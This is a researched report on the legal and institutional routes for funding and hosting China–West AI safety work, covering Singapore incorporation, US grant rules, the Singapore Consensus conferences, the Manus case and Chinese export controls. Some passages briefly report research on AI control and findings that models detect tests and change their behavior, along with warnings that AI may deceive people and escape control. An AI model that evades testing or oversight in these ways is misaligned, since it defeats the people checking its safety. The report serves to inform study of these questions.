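The appeal raised $12,365 of its $20,000 goal. Manifund's record of Sun's account shows seven donations, one of $12,000, or 97 percent of the money, and six totaling $365. The amounts next to the donors' comments suggest that three people gave the six smaller donations.

The large gift of $12,000 equals the budget for incorporation ($5,000) plus the month in Singapore, excluding stipends ($7,000). The donor probably meant to pay for the company and the trip but not for the founders' time. If so, lack of money would not explain a failure to incorporate, unless the founders spent more of the gift on the conference.

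Sun withdrew $12,220 around spring 2025 and the last $145 some months later. She posted a final report on the project in early 2026.

None of this establishes that Sun and Wang ever incorporated, and Sun's next application suggests they may not have. In *Travel support for Sarah (Yuanyuan) Sun to attend ControlConf from China*, she asked for $1,475 to fly from Shanghai to a San Francisco conference in April 2026. She described herself as an AI safety field builder "in China" and mentioned neither AI Governance Exchange nor a Singapore company. An inactive company could still exist, and Singapore's public company register would show whether one does.

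Sun had continued her work in the mainland without the nonprofit. She had run the Shanghai site of a hackathon on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted, and eleven teams took part. She also helped organize an online community with more than 5,000 members on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The community made videos every two weeks with guests from Shanghai AI Lab and Oxford. She said she might be the only person from the mainland at the conference, because the other Chinese safety groups she had asked were not going.

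Her career since the appeal is modest evidence that Singapore was not essential to this kind of work. A hackathon and a video series are cheap enough to run without a foreign grant. But the dialogue on hotlines and crisis protocols, which needed foreign partners, does not appear in the 2026 application.

### Stated reasons for choosing Singapore

In the version of the appeal that Manifund carried in early April 2025, the founders explained why they were not based in China by writing that "Non-profits in China are tightly controlled by government". The later version replaces that question with one about Singapore, and they answer it by praising the city's independence from both the American and Chinese governments. Sun did not explain the change. The new answer would cause less trouble if a mainland university or official read it.

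Neither version mentions Hong Kong or its security law. Hong Kong would have been cheaper on the budget alone. A guarantee company there needs two directors, but neither has to live in Hong Kong, so the founders could have filled both posts and saved the $1,500.

The founders also explained why they did not use a fiscal sponsor. "That would mean we have to register as a US based entity," Sun wrote, "we want to be Singapore based for neutrality". The legal claim is inaccurate, because a sponsored project does not have to register as an entity and not every sponsor is American. But Sun's worry about neutrality was reasonable. In the most common arrangement, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which signs its contracts and employs its staff. If the sponsor were American, a Chinese laboratory's agreement with AI Governance Exchange would be with an American charity.

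The money she did raise went through Manifund anyway. Its co-founder Austin Chen publicly approved the project and wrote that people who could link AI safety to China were "sorely needed". A Chinese partner who cared about American involvement would probably have minded this arrangement less than a contract with an American sponsor, though it was public.

Some donors thought Concordia AI already did this work. Sun replied that a Singapore base allowed "initiatives that Chinese organizations cannot due to sensitivity concerns", but she did not name any. Concordia already works with a Chinese laboratory, has an office in Singapore, and publishes test results that embarrass Chinese developers. The most plausible candidate is advising foreign governments on how to negotiate with Beijing, because Concordia's director sits on official committees in China and would have good reason to be careful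 about giving such advice.

Sun and Wang could give such advice because they had no official relationships to protect. A Singapore registration would have added little to that freedom, especially for someone who lived in Shanghai. Having no such relationships would also have limited their influence in China, a tradeoff reflected in the appeal, which puts international connections ahead of domestic influence.

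### American rules on a $100,000 grant

A private foundation in the United States can lawfully give money to a foreign organization for Chinese AI safety research, but Section 4945 of the tax code penalizes grants made without precautions. On such a grant of $100,000, the foundation would owe a tax of 20 percent, or $20,000, and a manager who knowingly approved the grant could owe 5 percent.

The foundation can avoid the tax by taking "expenditure responsibility". It investigates the recipient beforehand, signs an agreement that limits the money to charitable purposes, collects yearly reports and tells the tax authorities about the grant. The agreement must also bar the recipient from spending the grant on lobbying for legislation or on elections.

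Alternatively, a qualified tax adviser can certify in writing that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity. This "equivalency determination" means the foundation has less supervision to do, and it suits established organizations with many supporters. AI Governance Exchange got nearly all its income from one donor, so it would have been a poor candidate in the long run.

The foundation cannot get around these rules by paying an intermediary. If the foundation names a mainland laboratory as the real recipient of a grant to a Singapore nonprofit, American law treats the laboratory as the foundation's own grantee, so the nonprofit itself has to choose whom it pays. The foundation also has to check every recipient against American sanctions lists.

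| Recipient | Steps for the foundation | Steps for the recipient | Paying people in the mainland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland company | Expenditure responsibility, with the grant in a separate fund | Show its bank the papers for a foreign donation | The money is already there, but the grant itself probably breaks Chinese law |
| Mainland university | Expenditure responsibility, an equivalency determination, or proof that the university is a government body | Get internal approval and file a temporary activity with the police | The university pays its own staff and students |
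| Hong Kong nonprofit | Expenditure responsibility or an equivalency determination | Check the purpose against the city's security laws | A mainland partner files a temporary activity |
| Singapore nonprofit | Expenditure responsibility or an equivalency determination | Check the purpose against Singapore's rules on politics and charities | A mainland partner files a temporary activity |

### Giving the money directly to the mainland

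American law allows a charitable grant to a mainland company if the company keeps the money separate, but Chinese law blocks this route. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a company cannot be the mainland partner, and Article 5 bars foreign nonprofits from funding profit-making or political activities in the mainland. The company's bank can also ask for a notarized donation agreement under foreign exchange rules from 2009, so the transfer would be hard to keep quiet.

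The foundation could instead buy something from the company at a normal price, such as a translation or a set of test questions. This would be a purchase rather than a grant, and it is a reasonable way to pay for a small, well-defined task. But a $100,000 "service contract" for the company's own research program would look like a disguised grant, and the company's staff would bear most of the risk if the police treated it as one.

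A university is the best mainland recipient. American rules treat a foreign government body like a public charity, so if lawyers conclude that a state university counts as a government body, the foundation does not need to take expenditure responsibility. The grant must still serve purely charitable purposes. In China, the university can file the temporary activity, receive the $100,000 in its own account and pay its researchers. A two-year project needs a second filing halfway through, and the police can object to it.

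The exception for academic exchanges in Article 53 probably does not help the foundation, because it covers overseas schools and research bodies, not donors. The foundation could instead give the money to an American university that already works with Tsinghua. As long as the American university decides how to use the money, the foundation has made an ordinary domestic grant, and the two universities can cooperate under the exchange rules. This arrangement adds a second bureaucracy, and some American universities have ended Chinese partnerships under political pressure at home.

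In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has hosted much of China's safety discussion, on its Entity List. The listing does not forbid gifts of money, but anyone who sends the academy chips, software or unpublished technical data subject to US export controls generally needs a license. A grant for work on published research avoids most of these restrictions unless it includes access to restricted hardware.

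### Going through Hong Kong or Singapore

Hong Kong and Singapore are nearly the same for the American foundation. Both have common-law courts, companies limited by guarantee with audited accounts, and banks that accept dollars. Neither requires an ordinary nonprofit to get official approval for a foreign grant.

The differences affect the recipient. A Hong Kong nonprofit has to consider the national security offences before it accepts a grant, and grants for policy advocacy carry the most legal risk. A Singapore nonprofit faces lower legal risk for the same work, but probably higher costs for staff and for flights to meet mainland partners.

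To pay $50,000 of the grant to a laboratory in Beijing, a nonprofit in Singapore or Hong Kong still needs a mainland partner that can file a temporary activity. For a grant meant for a single university, the offshore nonprofit only adds costs and a second set of accounts.

The offshore route makes sense when the nonprofit spends the money outside the mainland. It can fly researchers to a workshop, support a mainland scholar visiting Singapore, pay translators who live outside the mainland, or employ its own staff to test openly released Chinese models. Sun planned this kind of work for her month in Singapore.

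### Charity status and fundraising in Singapore

A company limited by guarantee is not automatically a charity. In Singapore, a charity must normally serve the local community wholly or substantially, and at least two of its board members must be citizens or permanent residents. A group that works to connect China and the West would have difficulty meeting the first condition. It could argue that safer AI benefits everyone in Singapore, or add programs for local students and officials, which would take time away from its work on China.

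Without charity status, the group is not automatically exempt from income tax and has to establish which of its grants are taxable. American law does not require the status, because foundations can exercise expenditure responsibility over grants to recipients of any legal form.

The fundraising rules would affect the group mainly if it asked the Singapore public for donations. A public appeal for foreign charitable purposes needs a permit, and the organizers usually have to spend at least 80 percent of the proceeds in Singapore. The Commissioner of Charities can relax the 80 percent rule, for example for disaster relief. A private grant from an American foundation is not a public appeal and should not need a permit. A Singapore base therefore lets the group receive a few large foreign grants but makes it hard to build a broad local donor base, which leaves it dependent on foreign money.

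### Foreign influence and political activity

Parliament passed the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, or FICA, in October 2021, and it came fully into force in December 2023. One of its two main parts makes it a crime to conduct covert or deceptive online activity for a foreign principal against Singapore's interests, with up to 14 years in prison in the most serious cases, and lets the home affairs minister order platforms to block accounts. The other covers "politically significant persons".

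Political parties and members of parliament automatically count as politically significant. The authorities can add other people and organizations whose activities have a political end in Singapore, if they judge it to be in the public interest. Those they add must report their foreign affiliations and larger political donations every year, and the authorities can impose stricter conditions, including limits on foreign money. In February 2024 the government added the first individual, Philip Chan, a Hong Kong-born businessman who had attended China's annual political meetings as an overseas representative.

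FICA does not generally require nonprofits to register foreign grants. A workshop on testing methods with American funding and Chinese guests has no political aim in Singapore. The legal risk would rise if the group campaigned for or against a Singapore AI law, and would become serious if it hid a foreign sponsor. An article published under the group's own name that also named the funder would be hard to call covert. Hong Kong's external interference offence also requires something improper beyond the foreign money itself.

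Singapore had acted against foreign-funded political work before FICA. In April 2018 the company registrar refused to register OSEA, which two Singaporean activists wanted to use to edit the news site *New Naratif* and hold discussion workshops. The registrar called OSEA's purposes political and contrary to the national interest, and cited a $75,000 grant that its British parent company had received from a foundation linked to the financier George Soros.

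The OSEA case matters more to a small nonprofit than the prison terms in FICA, because the authorities can refuse to register a company even if no one has committed a crime. The activists in that case, however, wanted to discuss Singapore's own politics. A group whose constitution made plain that it would discuss Chinese laboratories and American policy would be much less likely to be refused.

Under Singapore's Public Order Act, an organizer needs a police permit to give a foreigner a public platform for a political cause, even indoors. In 2019 a court convicted the activist Jolovan Wham over a forum where the Hong Kong democracy campaigner Joshua Wong spoke by video call. A closed technical workshop doesn't need this permit, but a public debate on whether Washington should sell chips to China might.

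### Independence from Washington and Beijing

Sun was right about the company itself. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can dissolve a Singapore nonprofit or replace its directors. Singapore also markets this independence to businesses. Fortune (2026) attributes the country's appeal to AI companies as much to geopolitics as to economics, and quotes the head of Plaud, a San Francisco maker of AI notetakers, on the advantage over entirely American rivals.

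The group's claim to neutrality is weaker when it comes to funding. If most of its income came from American foundations, American tax law would shape what it could do. It could not use the grants to lobby, it would have to account for them each year, and the foundations would have to stop paying if the United States sanctioned one of its partners. Chinese officials could also cite this dependence as a reason to distrust the group. Money from a Singaporean or European donor would make it look more neutral, but few such donors fund AI safety work on China.

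Registering in Singapore protects people least. Sun was working in Shanghai by 2026, where the police could question her about a Singapore company as easily as about a mainland one. A nominee director in Singapore could not help her, and would probably want to resign if the group became controversial. A group that wanted the independence Sun described would need at least one founder who lived in Singapore and had no close ties to either country. Such a founder would also have made the $1,500 nominee unnecessary.

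## Singapore as a meeting place for Chinese and Western researchers

Researchers can benefit from Singapore's independence by flying in for a meeting, without registering an organization there. The best-documented example is a one-day government conference on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries worked on a common list of research problems in AI safety. The organizers published the list as the Singapore Consensus.

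### Who came in April 2025

The technology regulator IMDA convened the conference with support from the digital ministry. IMDA had planned for 50 people, according to its event page, *SCAI*, and about twice that number attended. Eight scientists drew up the program, including Yoshua Bengio and the Tsinghua University professors Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) lists about 110 contributors with their institutions. Fifteen worked for organizations based in mainland China: eight at Tsinghua, two each at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and one at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The United States had put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List a month earlier, but the academy's researcher still contributed to the same document as staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google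 DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

No Chinese AI company appears on the list. The Chinese side was made up of universities, state-backed institutes and Concordia, while the American side included the companies that build the most capable models. IMDA may not have invited Chinese companies, or the companies may have declined.

The list also includes officials from Singapore, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, but nobody from a US federal agency or a Chinese ministry. The contributors took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The news report *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) described "leaders from 11 countries", which makes the conference sound more official than it was.

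### How they agreed on a text

The eight scientists prepared a draft before the conference, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and on research agendas from companies, universities and Britain's AI Security Institute. All participants received the draft and commented on it in writing and in person over several rounds of revision. The final version came out on 8 May, twelve days after the conference. Song and colleagues do not mention a vote, and contributors made no commitments.

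The list has three parts. Research on risk assessment would improve ways to measure what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. An "uplift study", for example, compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without help from an AI system. Research on development would produce systems that behave as their designers intend, including models whose safeguards users cannot easily remove. Research on control covers measures used after release, such as monitoring, off-switches, and ways to supervise systems that might resist supervision.

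The text returns throughout to "areas of mutual interest", the concept that matters most for relations between China and the West. These are subjects on which rivals lose little by sharing what they know. Song and colleagues compare them to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus cooperate while competing for the same customers. A country that discovers that a new model could help criminals anywhere has good reason to warn others. But techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive, since a rival might use them for its own purposes. Song and colleagues therefore treat tests for dangerous abilities as only partly shareable.

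The text excludes research on AI policy, which kept out export controls on chips, probably the subject on which the Chinese and American participants would have disagreed most. It also sets no limits on what companies may build. It leaves open how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider this implausible and others likely.

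These omissions made agreement easier because someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who expects ordinary software failures can both support better tests. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist on the planning committee, told Davies that the conference corrected a false impression left by the Paris AI summit that February, where the United States and Britain had refused to sign the joint declaration. Researchers from rival countries did agree at the conference on what to study, but the dispute in Paris was over a statement by governments.

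### The 2026 edition

IMDA held a second meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the revised text in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attendance | More than 100 people from 11 countries | More than 100 people from 13 countries |
| Planning or steering committee members from mainland organizations | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
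| Chinese companies among the contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI |
| Parts of the research list | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Additional text | None | A companion report on managing AI agents |

The biggest change was the presence of Alibaba and ByteDance, which both develop leading models. DeepSeek was still not on the list. The Chinese side was also closer to government, with two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry that helps write Chinese AI standards. The list again included nobody from a US federal agency.

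Concordia AI also took on a larger role. Tse sat on the steering committee, a colleague was one of the three lead writers, and two others worked in the secretariat alongside Singaporean officials. Concordia knows the Chinese companies well, so it may have helped bring them in, though neither Concordia nor IMDA has said so.

Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate part because efforts to prevent harm had not stopped a growing number of incidents. This part covers, for example, faster repair of software flaws and shared reporting of accidents. They also gave more weight to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and estimated that these trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. Alibaba and other Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights.

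The 2026 text also expresses more concern about control. A year earlier, Song and colleagues had written that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues report that some models detect when researchers are testing them and change their behavior, which makes the tests harder to trust. They do not claim that any system has escaped human control.

The companion report covers AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. It compares rules or guidance on each principle from jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. This is closer to policy than anything in the 2025 text, although the main report still excludes policy research.

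Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their project. The contributors disagreed about which problems should come first, and they drafted in English. More importantly, some prominent incidents of the previous year involved problems that researchers already knew how to prevent, but companies lacked the incentive to do so. A conference of researchers has little power to change that.

The consensus could still influence research funding. Singapore's digital minister welcomed offers to fund projects on the list but named no donors or amounts (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). A project run jointly by a Chinese and a Western laboratory would be stronger evidence than a third agreed text that the meetings matter.

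### Why Singapore suited the conference

The government openly timed the first conference to coincide with ICLR, the machine-learning conference that Sun had also wanted to attend. ICLR ran from 24 to 28 April, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *Singapore AI Research Week 2025* (2025). In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), Teo said that ICLR had brought some 8,500 participants to the city, so it made sense to organize a research week around it. Many of the people IMDA wanted were already in Singapore, and their employers had paid for the flights.

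Coinciding with ICLR helped the first meeting, but more than 100 people still went to Sentosa for the second in 2026, when ICLR was in Brazil.

Singapore also has its own reasons to host. In her 2026 speech, Teo said the country could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete on trust instead. She also worried about depending on AI systems from a few foreign companies and countries. Bringing the makers of the leading models together gives Singapore some influence over models it cannot build itself.

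Singapore can serve as a meeting place because it works with both the American and Chinese governments. Teo said that Singapore had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance, and that AI safety had been a focus of its digital policy talks with China in 2024. Singapore was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024 without China.

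Singapore's AI Safety Institute does technical work with other countries. Its invitation to a social event, which was open to people who had not registered for ICLR, describes its mission as "advancing the science of AI safety globally" (Singapore AISI). Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) describes a joint test with South Korea's institute, in which AI agents carried out 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Some agents completed a task correctly but mishandled sensitive data while doing it.

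China and the institute have no comparable joint test on record, but Singapore has included China in regional work. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials for the OECD, lists China among the countries involved in a challenge in which people tried to make AI models misbehave in Asian languages.

The government has kept up this role as relations between the United States and China have become more strained. On 24 September 2026, the minister of state Tan Kiat How told a forum on ties between Singapore and China that communication channels should stay open even when competition is intense, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). A journalist, Damazo-Santos (2025), called the city a "neutral hub" in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*. Its neutrality between Washington and Beijing does not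 extend to AI safety. Two days before Tan's speech, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong joined 21 other leaders in calling for mandatory tests of frontier models before release, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports.

### Visas and travel

Neither Teo nor IMDA gave visas as a reason for holding the conferences in Singapore, but the country's visa rules probably made organizers more confident that both Chinese and Western researchers could attend. Since February 2024, Chinese citizens with ordinary passports have been able to visit Singapore for up to 30 days without a visa. Americans and most Europeans don't need one for a short visit either. A Chinese researcher invited to San Francisco has to apply for an American visa, and people who work on sensitive technology can wait weeks or months for extra checks.

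The visa argument for Singapore is much weaker when the alternative is Shanghai. Since December 2024, Americans have been able to stay in Shanghai for up to ten days without a visa if they are on their way to a third country. Many Europeans can enter China without a visa even if they are not travelling on to a third country. The remaining obstacles come mostly from employers. An American AI company may not want staff who know about unreleased models to travel to the mainland, or to take their work laptops there.

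Chinese researchers at state universities and laboratories usually need their institution's permission to go abroad, whether to Singapore or to California. Permission for Singapore may be easier to get because the trip looks less political, but that is a guess.

### FAR.AI's Singapore office

FAR.AI, the American nonprofit that Tse's interviewer compared with Concordia, opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore on 30 July 2026. Its chief growth officer, Edward Yee, cited the city's technical ambition, institutions and commitment to responsible AI, according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026). FAR.AI wants the office to be its center for Asia.

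Two government bodies already work with the group. IMDA has held events with it and has now expanded the partnership to study the risks of advanced AI. The Cyber Security Agency worked with FAR.AI on a discussion paper about securing AI agents, which they presented in 2025. The group also has research ties with the National University of Singapore's AI Institute through Mohan Kankanhalli, who sat on the steering committee of the 2026 consensus.

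None of the people FutureCIO quotes mentioned China or Singapore's neutrality. But in 2023 FAR.AI helped organize the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus, and FAR.AI includes *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* among its own research.

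This history gives FAR.AI the contacts to involve Chinese researchers in Singapore, but there is no public evidence that the new office does so. Such evidence could be a job advertisement that asked for Mandarin, as Concordia's did, or papers written with mainland colleagues. Some of the group's current work may make it harder to involve them, because research with a national cybersecurity agency on how attackers could exploit AI agents is awkward to share with scientists from a rival power.

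FAR.AI's office is better evidence that safety organizations come to Singapore for what the city itself offers. FAR.AI gets partners in government, a university and a regional base there, which would be reason enough to come even if it never met a Chinese researcher.

### Meetings inside China

Three months after the first Singapore conference, many Western scientists went to Shanghai for the World AI Conference on 26–28 July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance there, up from 15 the year before. The speakers included Bengio; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had also helped plan the Singapore conference; and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

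None of the first four International Dialogues on AI Safety, the most prominent series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI safety scientists, took place in Singapore. The first was near Oxford in 2023, the next two were in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and the fourth was in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the conference.

The Shanghai participants also went further than those in Singapore. They warned of growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. They called on developers to provide assurances of safety and on the world to adopt verifiable red lines for AI behavior. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun. A smaller group of people who already share a concern can write a stronger statement, but that statement is weaker evidence of what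 the wider field believes.

Shanghai also gave participants access to Chinese officials that Singapore could not offer. Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member, and separately met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the loss of control over AI, but the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed. In Singapore, the scientists could talk to a Singaporean minister and staff of Chinese state institutes.

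During the 2025 conference, Concordia AI held a closed workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, together with two Tsinghua institutes, two Oxford groups and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The workshop weakens Sun's argument that such sensitive work needs a Singapore base, at least for groups with Concordia's connections.

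A foreign group without such connections would find Singapore much easier, because it can book a room for a technical workshop there without first finding a Chinese partner or host university. Singapore's foreign-influence law is also unlikely to affect it.

Singapore's other advantage is who attends meetings there. In April 2025, Chinese researchers could talk to current staff of five large American AI developers and to officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes on the same day. The Westerners whom Concordia AI highlights in Shanghai were mostly professors and former executives, such as Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google. Former executives can speak more freely, but they no longer decide how their companies test models.

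The venue probably matters more to these Western employees than to their Chinese counterparts. An engineer from an American company who goes to Sentosa avoids the security questions that a trip to Shanghai would raise, but Chinese secrecy law binds a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab in both places.

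## The Manus case and Beijing's reach over Singapore companies

Chinese law can also affect companies that have moved to Singapore. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI company that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore less than a year earlier. No AI safety group is known to have had a similar experience, but the case is the clearest public test of how much being based in Singapore protects an organization when Beijing objects to what it does.

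### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Butterfly Effect began in Beijing in 2022 and makes Manus, an AI agent that can do market research or write software. More than 3.5 million people applied for early access before the official launch in March 2025, and state media praised Manus as a symbol of national innovation, according to Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026), a timeline by Agence France-Presse. That spring the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at about $500 million.

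In mid-2025 Butterfly Effect laid off dozens of people in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its core staff to Singapore and blocked Chinese users. A source who knew the company said it moved mainly because of an unexpected American investigation into Benchmark, under a program that restricts US investment in Chinese AI companies. It had originally planned to move only a small team that dealt with the United States. If the source is right, Manus moved to Singapore to protect itself from Washington, and Beijing was a secondary concern. The company did not answer the news agency's questions.

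Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion, and the deal closed that month. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an "acqui-hire", a purchase made largely to obtain a company's staff.

### A one-sentence order

Chinese state media reported in January that officials would check whether the sale complied with Chinese rules, including those on foreign investment (CGTN, 2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its one-line statement gave no reasons and, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes, did not name Meta.

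The office that issued the order applies the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), by a Beijing lawyer, explains that these cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China. Investors must file in advance if they will gain control of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Control can mean a majority stake, but material influence over a company's staff, finances or technology is enough. If the authorities prohibit a deal, they can make the parties restore the situation before it.

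*China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm O'Melveny, explains why Beijing probably chose this tool. China's rules on technology exports and data transfers do not allow regulators to reverse a change of ownership. An antitrust case would have taken longer and required regulators to show harm to competition and publish their reasons. The firm believes this was the first time China had used the measures to undo a completed deal.

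Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026). Beijing had an obvious basis for claiming jurisdiction because Butterfly Effect was still registered as a company in China. The case therefore does not establish that the measures reach a Singapore company with no related Chinese entity.

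Both law firms read the order more broadly. O'Melveny's lawyers point out that it refers to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which suggests that officials were looking past the corporate structure. Zhou argues that moving abroad does not help a company whose technology, data or key people remain closely connected to China. He thinks officials also worried about strengthening an American competitor and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation. These inferences are plausible, but the order gave no reasons that could confirm them, and both firms advise companies on such deals.

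### How the order took effect in Singapore

The parties complied with the order, so Beijing did not need a Singapore court to enforce it. Its most direct leverage was over the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that the authorities had barred both men from leaving China since March, a month before the order. They were based in Singapore by then, and the restriction could only work because they were in China at the time. The reported travel limits applied only to the founders, not to other staff.

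Meta began separating the businesses in June, when it cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, then planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. The Business Times reported later that month that Manus had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, Manus announced that it would resume independent operations.

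By October 2026 Manus had recovered commercially. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) reports a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and joined by Tencent and other existing investors. Earlier press reports had valued the company at $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. Manus was still based in Singapore, but it was building teams to develop products for the Chinese market it had left a year earlier. Both founders had attended its product launch in Singapore in September, so the travel limits had evidently ended or eased once the sale was undone. This suggests that officials used the limits to get the deal reversed.

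Singapore's government had no formal role in the case because the order required nothing of its courts or regulators. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) quotes a 2025 speech by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong on the country's stability and reliability, but no Singapore official on the order. The government may have raised the case with Beijing privately. Singapore's reputation as a neutral base suffered even though nobody interfered with the company's registration.

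### Why a grant is different from a sale

The measures that stopped Meta pose little risk to a nonprofit. A foundation that makes a grant to one gains no ownership, so the grant is very unlikely to count as foreign investment in a Chinese business.

The closest equivalent would be an American AI company hiring the whole team of a safety group founded in China and taking over its testing tools. Officials would also have to regard the tools as a key technology. That would be hard to argue for a set of test questions, but easier for software that gets a model to carry out cyberattacks. China's export controls are more relevant to that kind of software, because they can apply even without a sale.

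### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. Consultation ended on 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December, still treats the additions as a proposal.

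One part took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, exporters must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the 40 technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that registration applies when a foreign entity acquires ownership of a listed technology, receives permission to use technology from China, or takes control of technology in China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that the last condition effectively codifies the Manus case, and that a company could no longer escape the controls by moving abroad.

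The condition concerns technology "in China", so if a company had already moved its technology to Singapore, a later sale there might fall outside the wording. But the move would normally involve transferring or licensing the technology to the Singapore company, which also requires registration. The new rules would therefore probably apply to a future company like Manus when it left China, before any buyer appeared.

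For large models, the draft would require a license to export a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), source code or design if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it, a level that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October
- it has at least two trillion parameters, as four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3
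- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety

China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). AI safety groups share those aims, but China also has commercial and strategic reasons to keep its best technology at home.

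### Could safety evaluations fall under the controls?

The draft would not affect most ordinary testing from abroad. The ministry excludes using a model through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send it questions while it runs on the developer's computers. Technology already in the public domain is also exempt. The table applies the draft to what a Singapore safety group might do. No decisions exist yet, so the table relies on an interpretation of the draft's wording.

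| Activity | Likely position |
| --- | --- |
| Testing a Chinese model through an API | Outside the controls |
| Downloading and testing weights that anyone can get | Exempt as public technology |
| Publishing test scores | Not on the list |
| Receiving unreleased weights of a leading model | Registration now, a license once the list is final |
| Receiving a strong AI tool for finding software flaws from a Beijing colleague | The same, if the tool meets the technical thresholds |
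| Receiving a tool that writes malicious code able to attack critical systems | Prohibited under the draft if it meets the thresholds |

The last two rows concern groups that test whether AI can help attackers, because a good test often requires building a tool that works. The usual way to avoid the export restrictions is to publish the technology, but a responsible group would not publish an effective cyberweapon. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form covers exports without a contract, which may include code shared within a group. An engineer in Beijing who sends such a tool to the same organization's Singapore office could therefore be an exporter.

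Joint research may get easier treatment. Akin says an "automatic authorization" procedure may be available for open-source technology, research that uses overseas resources, and work on international standards. Colville doubts in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that anyone can yet say whether the system will be more than paperwork. Concordia AI was more confident about one effect, and titled its October brief on the subject "not the end of open weight".

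The "global top ten" condition relies on published evaluations from major testing organizations and includes safety performance, but it does not name the organizations. In principle, a good score from an independent safety evaluator could help bring a Chinese model under export control. That would give developers a reason to be wary of such evaluators.

Model access may also shrink before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest main Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to assist cyberattacks. Reducing dangerous abilities in public models is good for safety, but withholding weights makes independent testing harder, because outsiders can't examine a model's internal workings or check how easily its safeguards can be removed.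 Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for withholding the weights.

### Travel limits and pressure on people

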